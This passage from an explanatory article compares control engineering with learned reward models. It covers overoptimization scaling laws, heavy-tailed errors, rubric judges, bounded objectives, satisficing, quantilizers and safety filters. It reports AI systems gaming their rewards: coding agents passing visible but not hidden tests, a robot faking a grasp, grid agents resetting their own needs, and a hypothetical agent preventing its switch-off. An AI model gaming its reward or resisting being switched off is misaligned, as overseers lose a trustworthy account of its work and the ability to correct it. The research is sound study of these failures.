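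In practice, people compare most pairs only once, and a neural network learns to compute the score from the text. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. If the network scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty.

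Scores from a reward model learned from human preferences have no fixed zero or unit, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, unlike a temperature of 20 °C. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for the same question doesn't change which answers the model predicts people will prefer. The size of a point depends on how consistent people's choices are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in true reward by a noise scale, so the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score when people's choices are noisier.

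### The rise and fall of the true reward

There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far each method can go before it does harm. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true reward in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

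They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the optimised policy had moved from the original. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. If the new policy always gives one answer that originally had a 1% chance, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand candidates.

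With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the true reward is a²/4b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The true reward would return to its starting level only at d = 5, after about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning covers much larger distances, although it also needs a larger distance to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

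Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as size increased, so the peak was higher and came later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher true reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount. Pan and colleagues had found in several of their simulations that larger policies exploited a faulty objective more. Gao and colleagues' result is evidence that more capable agents don't always do so, though they tried only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward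 model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic.

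### Working outside the calibration range

Independent errors that follow a bell curve would not make the true reward fall (see the previous section). Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the reward model, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping.

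The level transmitter at Texas City failed in a similar way, since its reading stopped following the level once liquid covered the weight. An engineer can look up a transmitter's range in its data sheet. A reward model's range is roughly the kind of answer that people compared to train it, and the usual accuracy test covers only that kind. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same preferences about summaries. At the largest size, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy on new comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when the researchers used one model to select answers, others gave those answers significantly lower scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because the result of optimisation depends on how well the reward model ranks the best answers.

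Designers often try to keep the agent within range by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how far an agent can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In a model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and every answer is a possible reply to every question, the average gain is at most

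σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, a K above 7.1 cannot raise this limit. With 300,000, the figure is 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

The experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, even with about a third of the labels randomly reversed. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, with no human judges.

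### When a small change in policy hides a large error

A limit on KL divergence works only if large errors require large changes in the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

Suppose a fault gives one answer in a billion a score of 1,000, and one in a billion billion a score of 1,000,000. Ordinary answers score zero on average, and the answers affected by the fault are no better than ordinary ones.

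| Score of the faulty answer | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 |

The more extreme fault produces the same gain with about one five-hundredth of the KL divergence. If even more extreme faults exist, and their rates decline similarly, the agent can reach any average score while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, without improving its answers. By contrast, if scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an average gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

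Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. The scores of 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence above 13 and an average gain below 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty leads to good results if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors on ordinary answers and none on unusually good or bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go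 to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so an agent searching for high scores passes over the excellent ones.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, much as an instrument with a maximum reading cannot show an absurdly high one. But the cap creates a new fault if extreme outcomes matter. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

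### Redundant instruments with the same fault

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether several reward models are safer than one. They combined five at a time, for instance by averaging their scores. In some groups, the models had separate pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. In others, the models shared the same pretraining and differed only in how they had learned the preferences.

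With best-of-n on summaries, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. Groups of reward models that shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and groups of separately pretrained reward models reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

Averaging five reward models did not remove the faults that reinforcement learning exposed, because all five rewarded the same habits. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out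 numbers.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two thermometers beside the same fire both read high, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. In the previous section's example, one behaviour in a thousand fooled each sensor, and only one in a million fooled both, because the faults were independent. If a tenth of the behaviours that fool one sensor also fool the other, one in 10,000 fools both, and each try in a search is a hundred times more likely to find such a behaviour.

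Engineers reduce common causes of failure by using instruments that work on different principles. Pretraining the reward models separately is a small step in that direction, but they all still learned from the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several different language models to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

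### Drift and recalibration

Sensors drift because they wear or get dirty. A reward model's parameters stay the same during training, but its accuracy can still decline because the answers it scores keep changing. Testing it again on the original comparisons would not reveal the decline.

The remedy is to collect new comparisons of the agent's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If the agent covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra true reward of

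b d ln k

Two stages add 0.69bd, a third adds 0.41bd and a fourth adds 0.29bd. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many stages. In simulations with a stand-in true reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the agent could be optimised.

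Unlike recalibrating a thermometer, which doesn't affect the weather, retraining a reward model changes what the search optimises for. Retraining therefore has to continue for as long as the optimisation does.

### Checklists and judges

Many recent systems replace a single learned score with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Another language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted fraction met. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check the answer the way it can in arithmetic.

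*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two faults that would be familiar to a control engineer. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which is a measurement error. The rubric may also omit something important, so that even an accurate judge measures the wrong thing. The researchers trained models against one judge and evaluated them with three judges from other model families. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the false credit but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it rated the trained model above the original, but judges without a rubric rated the original higher.

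A better measuring instrument therefore doesn't make up for controlling the wrong variable. The same applies to automatic tests. Zhao and colleagues' coding agents wrote programs that passed such tests but often failed the hidden ones.

To monitor training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the agent's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is a gap between the two scores that widens during training. The size of the gap alone is weak evidence, because either judge may be generally too strict or too lenient, but a constant bias cannot make the gap widen. Engineers check a working gauge against a reference gauge in the same way, and both methods can miss errors that the pair shares. If both judges overrate the same trick, the gap stays constant.

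Introducing faults deliberately can show which errors a check would catch. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system in which researchers give the judge a known bias and study how training comes to exploit it. To address drift, *CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric during training. When an answer earns a high score without being better, the method adds or rewrites a criterion to correct the mismatch. The paper argues that improving the rubric only before training is not enough, because nobody can predict well which answers the agent will move towards.

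### Insulin control from a patient's preferences

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) also applies preference learning to the insulin problem from the earlier comparison of controllers. Patients look at their past glucose readings and draw a line underneath, from −1 to +1, showing how close each moment was to what they wanted. A reward model learns to reproduce the line. The researchers rejected pairwise choices because insulin acts over hours, and a choice between two long records doesn't show which dose made one better.

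The system first trains a cautious policy on a standard formula for glucose risk. It then adjusts this policy to the patient's reward model, penalizing departures from the cautious doses. The patient can set the strength of the adjustment with a slider. All training uses existing records, so a partly trained agent never doses a patient.

The researchers compared the system with a PID controller on three virtual patients, giving both the same range of glucose targets. The system's average total risk was 24,320, against 26,700 for the PID controller, though the PID controller did slightly better at a target of 160 mg/dL. In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in the healthy range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the system gave most of the extra insulin after the meal instead of before it. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the records,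 which came from a PID controller, varied too little in their pre-meal doses for the system to learn from.

One test involved a real fault in which a glucose sensor reads falsely low when the patient lies on it, leading the controller to cut the insulin. Labels that penalised this cut led the system to give about a third more insulin during such episodes, although it still reduced the dose somewhat.

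The system also tolerated bad labels. Its results deteriorated significantly only when every label was the reverse of what the patient wanted. The cautious starting policy and the records probably account for much of this, but they would also limit how far the system could adapt to a patient with an unusual but reasonable wish. The experiment is therefore better evidence for restricting how far a learned objective can change behaviour than for the accuracy of the objective. It provides little evidence about human judgement, because formulas simulated the patients' preferences and even the deliberate mistakes were reversed signs or random noise.

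### Preferences about outcomes nobody foresaw

Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C has probably been in a room at that temperature and will notice if it is uncomfortable. But choosing between two examples of behaviour often requires predicting how each will turn out. Benjamin Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of choosing between two cars, which may depend on how well the buyer expects each to age. The reward model is trained only on which car the buyer chose, so it may treat something the buyer valued as a means as if it were valuable in itself.

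A small example based on Van Roy's shows how much damage this can do. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success. When it succeeds, it reaches a halfway state worth −1, from which it can move to a goal worth 20 before returning to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose people approve of reaching the halfway state because they expect the goal to follow, so the reward model gives it +1. Under the reward model, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns only 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

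Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Van Roy describes an experiment in which people chose between short clips of play, and the agent trained on their choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. One remedy he describes is to score each clip by its rewards plus the estimated value of its final state. That value can then account for approval based on what a person expects to happen next, so the model doesn't have to treat the top of the ladder as a reward.

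This does not help when the forecast is wrong, or when people misjudge what they are seeing. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their own curves leave out this kind of error, because the model that labelled the answers also defined what counted as a good answer.

A reward model extends a set of human judgements to every answer the agent might produce, including kinds that nobody has seen, whereas a thermostat applies the occupant's judgement only to the temperature they chose. Setpoints can still have unforeseen consequences. The occupant may not expect the fuel bill, and in Skogestad's reactor a setpoint became impossible to reach when the feed changed.

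Van Roy suggests that agents keep learning about people's preferences while they act, and ask before doing anything risky when they are uncertain. Such an agent needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty, and disagreement between reward models is an obvious candidate. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, disagreement would not have revealed the excessive use of lists, because every reward model in the group favoured lists.

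## Is it safer to give a learning agent a setpoint than a quantity to maximise?

A reward model usually sets no score at which the agent should stop, so a longer summary or one more list can always seem better. A thermostat has a setpoint, and heating the room beyond it counts as an error. Some researchers therefore propose giving learning agents targets or acceptable ranges instead of quantities to maximise.

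### The case for a bounded objective

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, take the idea from biology. Organisms keep temperature, hunger and other internal conditions within limits (homeostasis), and too much of something they need can harm them as badly as too little. Control systems have a built-in notion of "too much", but a reinforcement learner has to get it from the reward. Pihlakas argues that goals with an upper limit lower the stakes of each objective and weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour.

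If the reward in Wiener's bottle factory is the number of bottles made, the millionth bottle adds as much reward as the first. If the reward is instead minus the squared difference between the number made and an order of 10,000, the 10,001st bottle reduces it.

Bounded objectives also discourage an agent from sacrificing one goal for another. Suppose an agent can supply ten units a day to two needs, A and B. If the reward is A + B, it scores 10 however it divides them. If each need has a target of 5 and the reward is

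−(A − 5)² − (B − 5)²

an even split scores 0, while giving everything to one need scores −50. For goods without a natural upper limit, such as income, Pihlakas and his co-authors recommend diminishing returns. With ln A + ln B as the reward, an even split scores 3.22 and a split of nine to one scores 2.20.

### A setpoint in a formula and a setpoint in a reward

The standard objection to setpoints is that an agent rewarded for staying close to one is still a maximiser. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reducing its deviations from its setpoints. The agent still looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards.

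The number 20 plays a different part in each of these formulas for heating a room:

feedback law: u = k(20 − y)

learning agent: choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of −γᵗ(yₜ − 20)²

The feedback law turns the present reading, y, directly into a command. When the reading is 20, the command is zero, whatever might happen tomorrow. (An integral term would cover the steady heat loss.) The second formula uses the setpoint to score every future the agent could bring about, and the search picks the policy with the best average score.

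An agent can therefore gain from further action even when the room is at exactly 20 °C. The expected squared error has two parts:

average of (y − 20)² = (average y − 20)² + variance of y

Suppose the average temperature is right, but it varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees because people open windows. The agent loses an average of 0.25 an hour, or 25 in total with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. If locking the windows reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the total loss falls to 1. The agent therefore gains 24, although the average temperature was already right. The feedback law gives the same command whether or not somebody is about to open a window.

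The target limits such gains to 25, so a penalty of 26 for locking the windows would always deter the agent, but only if the designer foresaw that it might lock them. If the reward were the temperature itself, or the number of bottles, no fixed penalty would be certain to outweigh what the agent could gain.

The squared-error penalty also has no upper limit. If somebody switches off the heating in freezing weather and the room stays at 0 °C, the agent loses 400 an hour, or 40,000 over 100 hours. Preventing the switch-off is therefore worth far more to it than locking the windows. A reward of 1 for each hour between 19 and 21 °C and 0 otherwise keeps the total between 0 and 100. Even then, an agent that can raise its chance of staying in the range from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 in expected reward, and it will do so unless something else in the reward function reduces the reward by more than that.

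Giving the agent a setpoint instead of a quantity to maximise doesn't protect the measurement. If the reward uses the sensor's reading, the agent can still get the reward by using the lamp beside the sensor to change that reading.

### A range instead of a point for insulin

Control engineers had already replaced setpoints with ranges in the artificial pancreas. Because healthy glucose is a range, they designed a form of model predictive control that penalises only predicted departures from a zone. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the same idea into a reward. Their agent received 1 for each step with glucose between 100 and 140 mg/dL. Outside that zone the reward fell gradually, to 0 at 54 and 0.5 at 300. (The printed formula gives these values only after its penalty terms are divided by 100.)

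They compared this reward with two that each have a single best glucose level. These use the Kovatchev and Magni risk scores, whose standard forms are lowest at about 112 and 139 mg/dL. All three rewards were tested with the same learning algorithm and settings, on ten virtual adults who ate ordinary, very large and irregular meals.

| Reward | Best glucose level (mg/dL) | Time between 70 and 180 | Time below 70 | Runs that stayed between 39 and 400 |
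|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 100 to 140 | 83.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Kovatchev | about 112 | 82.7% | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Magni | about 139 | 76.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The zone reward did best on every measure except the last, where it tied with Magni. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the extra freedom a range gives the agent. But time in the healthy range differed by 6.3 percentage points between the two setpoint rewards, and the zone reward beat the better of them by only 0.8 points. The shape of the score and the position of the target seem to have mattered more than whether the target was a range.

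The comparison was also uneven. With the zone reward, an agent lost 20 for letting glucose fall below 39 and 10 for letting it rise above 400. With the other two rewards, it lost 15 in either case. The heavier penalty for low glucose may explain part of the improvement there.

Another of their tests shows that a bounded reward does not make an agent safe outside the conditions it trained in. They adapted agents with the zone reward to new patients, using about six days of data per patient, then simulated unannounced meals much larger than any in training. Glucose was below 70 for 10.3% of the time under the agents, compared with 0.1% under model predictive control with a zone. When the researchers had that controller take over whenever an agent's several learned policies disagreed, the figure fell to 0.1%.

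### A capped reward that an agent can give itself

A reward with a firm upper limit might seem hardly worth exploiting. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive D was the sum of their squares, and each step paid the reduction in D. Over an episode of T steps these payments add up to

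(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because everything in between cancels. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot be negative, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 from its needs.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero. The number of training runs that learned the task fell from 71 of 80 without this action to 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid task, it fell from 20 of 20 to none.

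In principle, the cap worked as intended. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, while Metoyer found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46, with one or two resets along the way, on each of 200 layouts of the first task. But the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their actions remained close to random, and when needs grew slowly, the agents used the reset less often than they would have by chance. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, which is more cautious than concluding that the agents learned to tamper.

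A small penalty for using the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too little. The bounded reward helped when the agents could not reset it. All 20 runs learned the task with it, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for reaching the goal.

The experiment used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and the remedy requires the designer to know which action is tampering. It still shows a gap in the argument for bounded rewards. A cap limits what the best policy can gain from an exploit, but training may never find that policy.

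### Telling a language model what to hold constant

Pihlakas had earlier built eight grid worlds around homeostasis, diminishing returns and shared resources. For *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and presented similar problems as text to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current quantities, its earlier actions and a reward that correctly fell when a quantity went too far above its target.

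Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to hold near a target. When they had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often handled the task well for a while and then let one quantity grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity finished 10,978 above its target. The first quantity stayed within a few units of its target almost throughout.

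Adding only what was missing would have avoided this, because a controller that follows this rule never pushes a quantity above its target, though random fluctuations can. When a quantity was too high, the models had to do nothing, which they managed with one target but not reliably with two.

In another task, the model divided up to ten units a step between two goods with diminishing returns. One Claude 3.5 Haiku run split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first good and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was needed improved results but did not prevent all such failures. In a fourth task, which involved harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

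Pihlakas and Kuriakose published example runs and complete logs but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues think averages would hide the pattern, partly because runs that favour the first quantity would cancel out runs that favour the second. The examples therefore show that the failures occur, but not how often. Results from two small models also provide little evidence about the much stronger models that have followed.

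The cause is also uncertain. The models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent actions, which would explain the steady rise from 15 to 325. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training on simple sums of rewards encourages models to concentrate on one objective, but they tested neither explanation. The models were not trained on the rewards in these tasks, so the runaway cannot have come from an agent exploiting a bounded reward. It shows that describing a setpoint to a language model does not make it a feedback controller.

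### Accepting what is good enough

Another approach leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent chooses. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people often stop searching once they find an option that meets their threshold for what is acceptable. This is called satisficing. A satisficing heating agent might accept any plan that keeps the room above 19 °C and costs less than a set amount.

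How much a satisficing agent differs from a maximising one depends on its threshold. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out that satisficing becomes optimising when the threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best options. If an animal finds food on 60% of visits to one feeding ground and 50% of visits to another, only the first meets a threshold of 55%.

Simon's threshold also moves with experience. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) represents a manager's aspiration for improvement as

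new level = α × latest improvement + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.5, a manager who hoped for an improvement of 2 and got 6 will next hope for 4. An agent with this rule would raise its threshold after every success, so a designer who wants a limit should keep the threshold fixed.

Even a modest fixed threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses. If any plan meets the threshold, the highest-scoring plan does too, and a satisficer whose search finds that plan first will behave exactly like a maximiser.

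### Aiming for a range of outcomes

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) close part of this gap by setting upper as well as lower limits. The designer chooses several quantities to measure and specifies a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so it has no reason to buy an eleventh piece.

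Before each action, the agent works out which expected totals it could still achieve afterwards. It picks a candidate action fairly freely, then mixes in others so that the average stays within the aspiration. Suppose the agent should use 10 kWh in total. One action would commit it to using at least 12, and another to at most 8. It can toss a coin between them, then aim for 12 if it takes the first and 8 if it takes the second, which averages 10. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent can always keep doing this if the original aspiration was achievable.

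Because the agent is free to choose among candidates, it can also follow safety rules. For example, it can prefer actions close to those of people doing similar work, or avoid situations where a fault could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising these rules too, since that could bring back the original problem. They suggest making safer actions more likely without always choosing the safest.

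The guarantee covers only averages. A room that is at 10 °C half the time and 30 °C the other half has an average temperature of 20 °C. To avoid this, the designer has to ask for low variance as well. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the probability of every outcome, that there are finitely many states and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. Including the time in each state's description meets the last condition, but greatly increases the number of states. Dima and colleagues expect that learning can replace exact calculation, and report encouraging early results for a single quantity. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the learned estimates.

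### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as a record of what competent people do. It ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and randomly picks one of these in proportion to its original probability.

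This puts a limit on harm that holds however bad the proxy is. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1 again, so the quantilizer's probability is p(a)/q for an action in the top fraction and zero for one outside it. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability.) For every action, therefore,

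quantilizer's probability of a ≤ p(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × trusted distribution's expected harm

Suppose one action in 100,000 does 1,000,000 units of harm, the others do none, and a fault in the proxy gives the harmful action the highest score.

| Method of choosing | Probability of the harmful action | Expected harm |
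|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The quantilizer multiplies expected harm by 100 here, the most it can, because the harmful action is in the top 1%. Best-of-n sampling can return an answer a only if a is among the n candidates. The probability of that is at most n times p(a), the probability of drawing a in a single sample, so best-of-100 also multiplies expected harm by at most 100.

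A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. The policy in the earlier example raised the probability of a faulty answer from one in a billion to one in 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6, about 30 times that policy's, yet it could raise the probability of the same answer to at most one in 10 million.

The proof does not show that the trusted distribution is safe. If the people whose actions were recorded cause an accident once in 10,000 actions, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in every 100. A model trained to imitate those people may also take actions that they never would, and the limit on the quantilizer's harm is then based on the model's harm instead of the people's.

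Long tasks weaken the limit further if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, so the sequence occurs once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, each action can become 100 times as likely, so the sequence can occur once in 1,000 attempts, which is a million times as often. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions limits the increase to a factor of 100 again, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, and a record of human work contains few examples of any long plan.

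Dima and colleagues object that a quantilizer still ranks actions by a single number, which they consider too restrictive for many tasks. The inequality also limits a quantilizer's expected benefits as well as its harms. If engineers would find an excellent new reactor design once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10,000. Reducing q to one in a million could make the discovery certain, but could also raise expected harm to a million times what the engineers would cause.

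## Can the restrictions of classical control be put back into a learning system?

A quantilizer restricts an agent by keeping its behavior close to what people already do. Control engineers more often give a machine a fixed formula, fit an interlock or set limits on temperature and speed. Researchers have tried to add similar restrictions to learning systems, including restrictions on the training itself.

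### Learning only the gains

The most direct way to restore a controller's structure is to keep the PID formula and let the agent learn only its gains. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) treats a PID controller as a neural network with four adjustable weights. Three are the usual gains, and the fourth sets how strongly back-calculation corrects the integral term when the actuator is at its limit. A much larger critic network guides the training, but only the four-weight controller runs the plant. Training can start from gains that engineers already use on that plant.

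This structure can protect against a badly chosen reward. The first section's cost function for a heated room, (T − 20)² + 5h², is lowest at 16.7 °C. In a long run, a search over PID gains would set the integral gain to zero and the proportional gain to 1 kW per degree, which holds the room at that temperature. If the designer instead fixes the integral gain at a positive value, a stable loop with a strong enough furnace settles at 20 °C whatever the reward, and the reward affects only how the room gets there.

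The method of Lawrence and colleagues can produce unstable gains during training, although they describe it as "inherently stabilizing, both during and after training". In simulations, they trained three controllers, updating the gains at every time step, every tenth step or once per run. All three ended with similar gains, but the one updated at every step passed through unstable gains on the way. The method also leaves the anti-windup weight untrained unless the actuator reaches its limit during training.

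Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*, judged each set of gains on a complete response to a setpoint change. They note that switching between two controllers can make a loop unstable even if each is stable on its own. In one simulation, the plant's response to its actuator grew by 30% over 400 runs, and the method kept the error roughly constant by adjusting the gains. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a fallback that restores a baseline set of gains when a run's score crosses a threshold.

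Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, change a PID controller's gains at every step. They use a model of the plant to predict rewards several steps ahead, and blend new gains with earlier ones to avoid sudden jumps. They report better tracking than earlier learned PID tuners, and tested the method both in simulation and on a drone. But a network that can choose new gains at every step can produce almost any command, so the PID formula no longer restricts it much.

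Some theory exists for linear systems. In *Reinforcement Learning of Structured Control for Linear Systems with Unknown State Matrix*, Mukherjee and Vu (2020) learn gains under a fixed structure, for example one in which each of six machines receives measurements only from its neighbours. They prove that the resulting loop is stable and bound how much worse it performs than one with an unrestricted controller. The proof assumes that a solution with the required structure exists, and they say that which structures guarantee this is still an open question. If the plant is unstable, the method also needs a stabilising controller to start from.

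Evidence from real plants is limited. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes reinforcement learning on physical systems as "sparse" and finds that it mostly involves PID tuning or problems with few variables. Restricting a learner to the PID formula reduces performance little where PID control is nearly good enough, as in the Industrial Benchmark, where a PI controller with two well-chosen settings matched the best network. It reduces performance more when the task needs behaviour the formula cannot produce, such as warming a house before its occupants wake.

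### A filter between the agent and the plant

Another approach lets the agent propose any command but checks each one before it reaches the plant. One example is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to methods for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the plant. A simple backup controller can keep the plant safe, and a monitor triggers the switch to it. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

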